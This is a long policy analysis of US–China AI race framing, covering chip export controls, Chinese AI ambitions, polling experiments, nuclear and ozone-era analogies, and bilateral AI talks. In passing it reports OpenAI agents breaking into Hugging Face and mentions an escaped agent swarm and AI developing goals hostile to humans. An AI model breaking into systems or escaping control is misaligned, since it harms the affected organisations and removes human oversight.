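Whether someone supports keeping chips from China depends partly on how soon they expect very powerful AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that human-level AI is near "a distraction". If he is right, a temporary lead in models matters less and market share matters more. Officials who doubt the developers' warnings therefore have less reason to restrict chip sales to China.

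Trump has gone back and forth on selling chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that in 2025 he let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, which angered national security experts. Within a week of Chhabra's testimony, he agreed to H200 sales under conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A president who was certain that the winner in AI would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell his main rival chips that could help it catch up.

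By November 2026 policy was tightening again. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, a gap Chhabra had asked officials to close. In early December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that his company had broken no trade laws. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, claims that $10 billion of restricted chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military despite the controls. If even part of that is true, the effect of well-enforced controls is still unknown.

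The evidence so far suggests that chip export controls hurt Chinese AI developers. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, DeepSeek's chief executive was quoted as saying that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of the chips produced by Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

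Sacks replies that cutting China off from American chips gives it a stronger reason to build its own. Anthropic points out that Beijing was spending heavily on chipmaking years before the controls began. So selling chips to China would probably not persuade it to stay dependent for long, though American companies would earn money in the meantime.

### Which race is China in?

Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers. The superpowers' rivalry combines commercial competition, military competition and possibly a race to superintelligence, and evidence of one of these is not evidence of the others.

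China competes hard commercially. Under its AI+ policy, the State Council wants at least 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030 (OhmyNews, *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*). In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan describes developers who compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants them to. Officials also want to monitor and steer how people use AI throughout the economy (VandeHei, 2026, *Inside China's mind on AI*).

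Chinese models have many users abroad, though American models still bring in more money. In one week of October 2026, DeepSeek handled 35% of the text processed by the 20 most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models.

There is also good evidence of military competition. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army buys commercial AI models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Anthropic has a reason to emphasize military use because it wants export controls on chips, but the Chinese government openly promotes the transfer of commercial technology to its military. An agreement to slow down the most capable models would not necessarily end this competition, because countries can build better drones without superintelligence.

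The argument that China is not racing to superintelligence comes mainly from Ó hÉigeartaigh. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned about the effects of race rhetoric but acknowledged that China's ambitions were real. He and the researcher Kristy Loke made a fuller case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted human-level AI was imminent, that China's leaders had not made it a national goal, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argued that American companies were racing one another and using the threat of a Chinese victory to justify it.

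In a later essay, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as accepting that AI might one day let a leading country make its advantage permanent, but he doubts that China is currently organising itself to get there first.

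Chinese policy documents largely support him. The AI+ policy does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", so even this promise may be weaker than it sounds in English. Beijing has also not pooled the country's computing power, as a state project would probably require.

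Published plans reveal little about secret ones, as the original Manhattan Project showed. But a secret programme of the kind American developers think necessary would need huge numbers of advanced chips, and China is short of them.

That shortage makes China's restraint harder to interpret. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips and less capital, it would not make sense for Chinese companies to commit everything to scale. If so, China may put adoption first because it lacks the resources to pursue scale, and it could change course if it got more chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about China's present aims can therefore support Anthropic's argument for keeping chips away from China.

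### Evidence that China may be joining

Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build human-level AI. Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. Chhabra testified that President Xi Jinping told a meeting of senior Communist Party leaders in April 2025 that China should "firmly seize the initiative in AI". In the same remarks, Xi admitted that China lacked key technologies. His remarks fit an effort to lead in AI generally at least as well as they fit a race to build superintelligence.

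Spending used to be one of the clearest reasons to doubt that the race framing described China. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. The comparison leaves out China's largest technology companies, whose spending has since grown quickly. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has borrowed $29.6 billion to help raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, and that Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 176% higher than a year earlier.

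Much of this money may be going towards serving customers. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, handled almost three times as much text a day in June 2026 as at the end of 2025. Data centres can both answer customers' questions and train better models, so the spending does not show which purpose matters more.

The small gap between Chinese and American models is also ambiguous evidence of a race, since Chinese companies can follow American ones closely without their government wanting to overtake the United States. Qian thinks Americans who say China is catching up often mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

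The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that, in the second half of 2026, Zhipu said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. This is one observer's view, but it is more recent than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's article.

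Official concern about the danger grew as well. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and its views may not reflect government policy. Four days later Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, although China's short account of their meeting adds little detail.

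On this evidence, Chinese companies have started to pursue the technology American developers are racing to build, while their government still puts the adoption of AI first. An American leader who refuses to slow down on the grounds that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence is relying on the least certain claim about the rivalry. But Amodei's fear that Chinese companies would pull ahead during a long slowdown does not depend on Beijing's intentions.

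### Could the framing make itself true?

Even if China is not racing now, it might start because Americans say it is. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that this risk matters more than whether the race framing is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

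The race framing could help create a race, most directly through policy. If Washington restricts China's access to chips because it expects a race, Beijing has a stronger reason to make its own and to look for ways to retaliate. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes this as a "snowball effect" that could extend to Taiwan.

The framing could also weaken people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Trump published his action plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. American politicians face similar pressure. When Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

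In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing fears that governments that already distrust each other could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack and respond before anyone had worked out what happened. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, an American company, had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing might not have believed that it was an accident. Xiao recommends starting with small steps, such as a way to communicate about incidents and joint exercises on how systems fail.

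These mechanisms are plausible, but there is limited evidence that they have already changed China's aims. Beijing announced its ambition to lead in AI before most of the American lobbying and was investing in its own chips before the controls. Chinese companies may have taken up recursive self-improvement because it appeared to work for American ones, regardless of what American politicians said. Nine years after Altman reportedly described a Chinese Manhattan Project for AI, no public evidence of one has appeared. The agreement Trump described after meeting Xi suggests that the race framing has not ruled out cooperation.

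The race framing has probably had a clearer effect inside the United States, where it gives companies a patriotic reason to move as fast as competition already pushes them to. OpenAI competes more closely with Anthropic and Google than with DeepSeek. Congress could slow all three American companies equally without China's consent, and none would fall behind the others.

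## Does race framing change what people and officials support?

If race framing is persuasive, Americans who hear that China might pull ahead should become more supportive of faster AI development or less supportive of safety rules. Researchers can test this by giving people different messages and comparing their answers. The most direct test suggests that an extra warning about China barely changes public opinion. Researchers know much less about how officials respond, and they can't run this kind of experiment on a president.

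### A test from 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 and published the results in January 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report for a research centre on AI governance, describes the experiment. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. Everyone else also read one of three messages, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

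- People in the nationalist group read that the United States should invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. A quotation from a leaked memo by a senior American security official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- People in the war-risk group read that the two countries might rush to deploy military systems they could not control. A quotation from Elon Musk named competition over AI as the likeliest cause of a third world war.
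- People in the common-humanity group read the same warning about military systems, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be a disaster for civilisation or, with proper management, a benefit to the world.

Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some of its advantages. The average scores below are calculated from the answers that GovAI published.

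| Group | People | Agree with more military investment | Average score for investment | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49.4% | 0.61 | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 0.54 | 45.9% |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1% | 0.45 | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 0.60 | 51.2% |

The nationalist message did not increase support for military investment. Support was slightly lower among people who received the message than in the control group, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

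GovAI reports that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure is the relative difference in average scores, which were 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 in the war-risk group. The share who agreed was only about three percentage points lower in the war-risk group, while the share who opposed was about six points higher (19.8%, compared with 13.8%). About one person in eight answered "I don't know", and the researchers gave these people the overall average score, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*.

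Even this effect may be fragile. The common-humanity group read the same warning about uncontrollable weapons, yet its support for investment hardly differed from the control group's. Musk's talk of world war may explain the difference, or the result may be due to chance. The study tested how three messages affected agreement with two statements, which makes six comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, the chance of at least one statistically significant result by the usual test was up to about one in four.

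Zhang and Dafoe also measured only what a nationalist message adds to race framing, not the effect of race framing by itself, because the control group had already read that an arms race was under way. They asked participants about military spending rather than whether a company should delay a new model, and they ran the experiment four years before ChatGPT came out.

Participants did not treat investment and cooperation as opposites. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation between their answers to the two statements was −0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other. The correlation was −0.12 in the war-risk group, where a few more people may have seen a conflict between the two.

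### Messages that did change opinions

Other experiments show that a short message can change what people want done about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development. In one control group, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already supported a ban. So fixed opinions about AI don't explain why the nationalist message failed. It may have failed because losing a technological lead is harder to picture than deception in an election.

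Warnings of catastrophe also have some effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research programme of Zurich's universities. They saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits.

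Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater worry. They were testing a charge that critics of AI companies often make, that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as biased software.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the result does not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Legislatures have limited committee time, so a bill on extinction risk could displace one on biased hiring software even if voters still cared about both.

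Worrying people is also easier than getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Their account fits the midterms, in which few winning candidates talked mainly about catastrophe.

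A leader might weaken support for slowing AI more effectively by denying the danger than by invoking China. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that Americans who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These correlations don't show that changing people's sense of the risk would change their policy views. But if it would, Trump's "It's going to be fine" could weaken support for slowing AI even among people who never think about China.

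### What people choose when a pollster mentions China

Several pollsters have asked Americans about AI safety and competition with China, usually for a sponsor with views of its own. TIME reported a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path for AI. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) covers a poll that the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members' work AI threatens, commissioned. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes results that the polling company Change Research published itself.

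RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) report surveys that asked only about leadership in AI. RAND funded its survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

| Poll | Sample | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A "careful controlled approach", or moving "as fast as possible" to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
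| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if the United States might lose its lead to China | A majority preferred stricter rules |
| Human Artistry Campaign, March 2026 | Not reported | AI guardrails, copyright, and leading China in technology | Guardrails and copyright were more popular than leading China |
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important it is for the United States to be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10 | 37% answered 10, and 72% answered 6 or more |
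| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% said extremely or very important, and 22% said not too or not at all |

The AI Policy Institute's wording favoured the cautious answer. It described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter could choose it out of fear of China. In another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and demanding tests. Only 23% preferred to build as fast as possible and outpace China. But the cautious option assumed that America would keep its advantage, so respondents could choose it without accepting that America would lose the race.

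Change Research's poll came closer to the dilemma Trump describes, because it told voters that stricter rules might make the country lose its lead. Even then, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were less favourable than Democrats. Swartz gives neither the exact question nor the percentages, which readers have to sign up to see, so it is unclear whether a majority means 51% or 80%.

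A Change Research poll of 2,299 voters in March 2025 had a similar result when the stated downside was that American companies would become less competitive globally. The results Swartz reports from the company's February 2026 poll, which is sometimes grouped with these polls, are instead about how people expect AI to change their lives. Seventy percent of voters expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more of them expected a change for the worse than for the better.

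The Human Artistry Campaign's result shows which ideas are more popular, but not what people would give up. Someone can prefer guardrails to beating China and still drop them if they seem likely to let China win.

RAND overstated its own finding in the opposite direction. It took the ratings as a "resounding yes" to whether Americans see AI as a competition the country must win. But respondents rated the importance of leadership without being told of any trade-off, so their ratings don't show what they would give up for it. People would probably also give high ratings to cheap electricity, good schools and safe AI.

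### How people can want both leadership and caution

These polls are compatible. If 72% of Americans value leadership and 75% prefer a careful approach, at least 47% must hold both views, since the two figures add up to 147%. The exact overlap is uncertain because the polls were a year apart and used different samples, but it is likely to be large. Change Research's March 2025 survey found majorities for both stricter rules and keeping America's lead over China.

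One explanation is that many people don't believe safety rules would make the country lose its lead. The Frontier Act's sponsors take the same view, and so did President Biden in his January 2025 farewell address. Abiri quotes him warning that AI without safeguards could create new threats and insisting that America, not China, must lead its development.

People may also have different measures in mind. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. A voter can support both that ban and strict testing at home without feeling any conflict, much as Amodei does.

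Many Americans also don't think their country leads China in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced and only 12% said the United States was, while a third were not sure. In the 2018 survey, 53% already rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of America's. Both Trump and Amodei think the United States is ahead. A voter who wrongly believes that China leads may not worry that safety rules would endanger an American lead, or may want to drop the rules to catch up.

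Older people and Republicans care most about leadership. Pew found that 56% of Americans aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. So did 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Even if the argument about China doesn't change many minds, it may still be useful to a Republican politician because it appeals to what his voters already care about.

A better poll would tell people what they would give up with each choice. A pollster could ask whether people would support a 90-day version of Amodei's waiting period if it cut America's lead from ten months to seven, and then repeat the question with a lead of two months, or none. The answers would show how much of the lead people are willing to give up, which officials in Washington have not said either.

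### China and Europe

The preference for safety extends beyond the United States. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They repeatedly asked each person which of two invented proposals for regulating AI they preferred, and varied the proposals' features at random to measure how much each feature mattered.

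In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than proposals that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and much weaker in China, where the result could be due to chance. People in most of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. This could reflect rivalry between the two leading countries. However, Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell respondents that safety rules might help a competitor, so they did not test race framing.

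Chinese opinion is harder to measure, and one of the more detailed sources covers only students at elite universities. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, 80% of them agreed AI would do more good than harm. They also ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Yet in the forum version of the *Survey*, 60.7% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Americans in Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave, on average, a 48% chance that the two countries could work together to make AI safe and aligned with human values.

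### What researchers know about officials

A leader's advisers may not share the public's preferences. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Few of these people hold office, but officials are more like them than like the average voter.

The closest researchers have come to testing messages on politicians is a study of state legislators. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, tested different ways of presenting AI to the legislators and found that stories were as persuasive as expert information. This suggests that a vivid story about a Chinese victory could compete with a careful technical briefing about misalignment. A vivid story about an escaped swarm of AI agents could equally help those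 warning of catastrophe. State legislators have little to do with defence or trade, so they may react to China differently from members of Congress.

Surveys of state and local officials show their views and how those views differ by party, but can't show how a message about China would change them. *How new issues become polarized* uses a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states and case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how an issue that began with support from both parties can divide them. If that happens with AI, a legislator's party could predict their vote better than anything they hear about China.

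The evidence about Congress consists mostly of what its members say. Abiri quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation. Such quotations show that politicians use the argument, but not how anyone would have voted without it. Samm Sacks' remark that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done in Washington has the same limitation. Mentioning China may persuade officials who had doubts, or it may give those who already agreed an easier way to defend the proposal in public.

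### Does the framing cause dismissal or justify it?

Two leaders could give the same speech about China while refusing to slow AI down for different reasons. One fears China. The other dislikes regulation and wants the economy to grow, and he mentions China because it sounds better than an economic argument. An agreement under which China also slowed down would remove the first leader's objection, but the second would look for another reason to refuse.

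Trump has consistently made the argument about China, but he probably would have done so whether he believed it or simply found that it worked best. His approval of chip sales to China doesn't settle which is true, because he may define winning the race by sales rather than by who has the best models.

Alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek can't have caused Trump to revoke Biden's AI safety order or sign his own. He had already done both when DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States in late January 2025, which alarmed many Americans. He could still have been acting on older fears about China.

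Researchers could separate the two explanations more clearly with an experiment on congressional staff and former officials. Everyone would read the same proposal for a 90-day wait. One group would read nothing about China. A second would also read that Chinese companies were close behind and faced no such limit. A third would read that China had accepted the same wait and allowed inspectors to verify it. Researchers would then ask participants whether they opposed the proposal and why. The table gives invented results that would fit each explanation.

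| Share who oppose the wait (illustrative figures) | China not mentioned | China faces no limit | China accepts the same wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| If fear of China causes the opposition | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| If China mainly provides a reason | 60% | 61% | 59%, with growth or freedom given as the reason instead |

The most important group is the one told that China had agreed to wait, because its members can no longer object that waiting would benefit China. The researchers would have to ask them whether they believed the inspectors could detect cheating, since anyone who didn't believe this would still have an honest reason to fear China.

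Such a study would need about 170 people in each group, or 510 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in opposition from 60% to 45%. Congress has only 535 voting members, most of whom would never answer, so surveying their staff is more realistic.

The experiment would show how people who advise politicians respond to the argument, but a president might respond differently. To learn why Trump decided as he did, historians would need the memos and drafts his officials wrote beforehand. If those documents show that officials seriously considered slowing AI down and rejected it because of China, fear of China was probably a cause. If officials had already settled on deregulation and added China when they wrote the speeches, it was a justification. The documents may stay closed for years, but Beijing could provide an earlier test by publicly accepting limits on its own developers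 that outsiders could check.

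## When have leaders acted on such warnings despite a rival?

The memos that would explain Trump's decisions are not yet public, but historians have long had access to similar papers about older warnings. Leaders dismissed the atomic scientists' warnings in 1944 and 1945, yet by 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Famous cases like these are too few to prove a rule, but they show which explanations are incomplete.

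### The atomic scientists

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned that Britain and the United States were building an atomic bomb. He expected the Soviet Union to build one too. He wanted the two governments to tell Stalin that the project existed, without revealing how to make a bomb, and to propose international control while the three countries were still allies.

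Bohr met Winston Churchill on 16 May 1944. Churchill spent much of their half-hour meeting arguing with his own science adviser, and thought the weapon would just be a bigger bomb. When Bohr asked if he could write to him, Churchill reportedly said he would be honoured, as long as the letter was not about politics. That September, Churchill and President Roosevelt agreed to keep the project secret and make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been passing secrets to Moscow for about three years.

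Bohr's plan might have failed even if Churchill had accepted it. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway doubts that an early approach would have stopped Stalin from wanting his own bomb.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, asked the government to demonstrate the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before deciding whether to use it on Japan. They argued that Soviet scientists could catch up within a few years, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent an arms race.

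Franck took the report to Washington and left it with an aide because the secretary of war was unavailable. An official committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. A panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, then said they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Officials could therefore reject the Franck Report and still claim to be following scientific advice. Some also saw rivalry with the Soviet Union as a reason to use the bomb. Leo Szilard, one of the seven, recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, had told him the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable.

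Oppenheimer met President Truman on 25 October 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima was already widely known, and urged international control of atomic weapons. By most accounts, Truman asked when the Russians would get the bomb and, when Oppenheimer said he didn't know, answered "Never." Oppenheimer said he felt he had blood on his hands, and Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

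Truman disliked Oppenheimer but did not reject everything he asked for. In 1946 Truman's government proposed an international authority over atomic energy, in a plan that drew heavily on Oppenheimer's work. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

This history fits poorly with the idea that a country will slow down once it is far enough ahead. In 1945 the United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs, the largest possible lead. It offered to share control but kept building bombs while it waited for an answer.

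### The missile gap

The belief that America was behind the Soviet Union drove American policy between 1957 and 1961. After the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American analysts feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1958, US intelligence estimated that they could have 500 by about 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting about his factories.

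President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but he couldn't explain his doubts without exposing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won, though the United States was actually ahead. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped to cut the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and later evidence suggests there were about four.

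The build-up continued after the new evidence ended the scare, and Kennedy's government went on to plan a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

Fear of a rival can move a government quickly even when the fear is unfounded, and the resulting programmes can outlast it. Today's fear of China has some basis, since Chinese models are close behind American ones. But governments still have reason to check claims about a rival's intentions, such as Altman's 2017 story of a Chinese Manhattan Project, before basing policy on them.

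### The test ban of 1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers had predicted. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died that September. Campaigners began to demand an end to testing. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth and measured their strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that builds up in bone. This gave people evidence about the fallout in their children's bodies that did not come from the weapons laboratories.

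Negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests began in 1958 and stalled over inspections. Instruments could detect distant explosions in the air, but could not reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. By early 1963 Kennedy wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil. Khrushchev, who suspected spying, offered two or three.

The United States and Britain had proposed a test ban that left out underground tests, and the Soviet Union had refused it as recently as August 1962. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. In the letter that closed the crisis, Kennedy told Khrushchev that they should give priority to a test ban. In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty within two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the other's tests from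 outside.

The proposal for a nuclear test ban predated the Cuban missile crisis, so the crisis seems to have changed the Soviet response to it. Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China may also have contributed. Public fear of fallout better explains why a ban was under discussion at all.

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up less in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than it appeared. Kennedy promised his military chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests to win their support, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race.

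### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, disputed the evidence but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health.

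The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while European producers largely carried on. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFCs in September 1986, and two months later the US government proposed a freeze followed by a near-complete phase-out.

DuPont's change of position made it hard to argue that limits would ruin American industry, and it gave American producers a reason to want a treaty that also bound their European competitors. But the Environmental Protection Agency had been working on controls before DuPont changed its position, and the government asked for much deeper cuts than the company wanted. Some of Reagan's officials still objected in 1987. His interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead, but Reagan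 backed the negotiators.

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol that September and agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet firmly established what caused the ozone hole. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. It announced a complete phase-out 20 days later, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica.

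DuPont also expected to make money. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that international rules suited the company because they would create a market for the substitutes it was developing. This financial interest would discredit DuPont's support for the treaty by the standard that critics apply to Anthropic, but the treaty still helped protect the ozone layer.

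The Soviet Union also signed the Montreal Protocol, after winning an exception for factories it was already building. But military rivalry was not at stake, because neither superpower thought that giving up CFCs would make it lose a war.

### Washington and Beijing before Mythos

American and Chinese leaders began talking about the dangers of AI in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. Their officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended and said the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

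Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The statement covers only that decision, so either country could still use AI to watch for an attack or advise on a response. It includes no inspections, but neither leader wanted to let a machine make the decision, so the promise required them to give up almost nothing and cheating would have gained them little.

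Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but he told the Los Angeles Times that the team didn't seem particularly interested. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

### What Mythos changed

Anthropic described its Mythos model in April 2026 but declined to release it publicly because of its hacking ability. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and nearly 300 flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20.

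Within weeks, American officials were exploring an emergency channel with Beijing, and they told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted the discussions. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reports that White House officials also said such systems made a channel essential. China had its own reason to worry, because Anthropic had excluded it from the early access that others were using to repair their software.

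The officials involved gave Mythos as their reason, which is fairly good evidence that it mattered. The warning about Mythos was also unusually easy to believe, because a program's owners can check a reported flaw themselves, which nobody can do with a forecast of extinction. But a summit was due in May anyway, and both governments needed something to agree on. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the earlier talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like its past climate talks with Washington.

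Trump said on 15 May, as he returned from Beijing, that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Tech Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold such talks "because we are in the lead". Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, doubted that Beijing would negotiate in good faith, because he thought its first priority was catching up.

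A month later Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

### From Washington to Shenzhen

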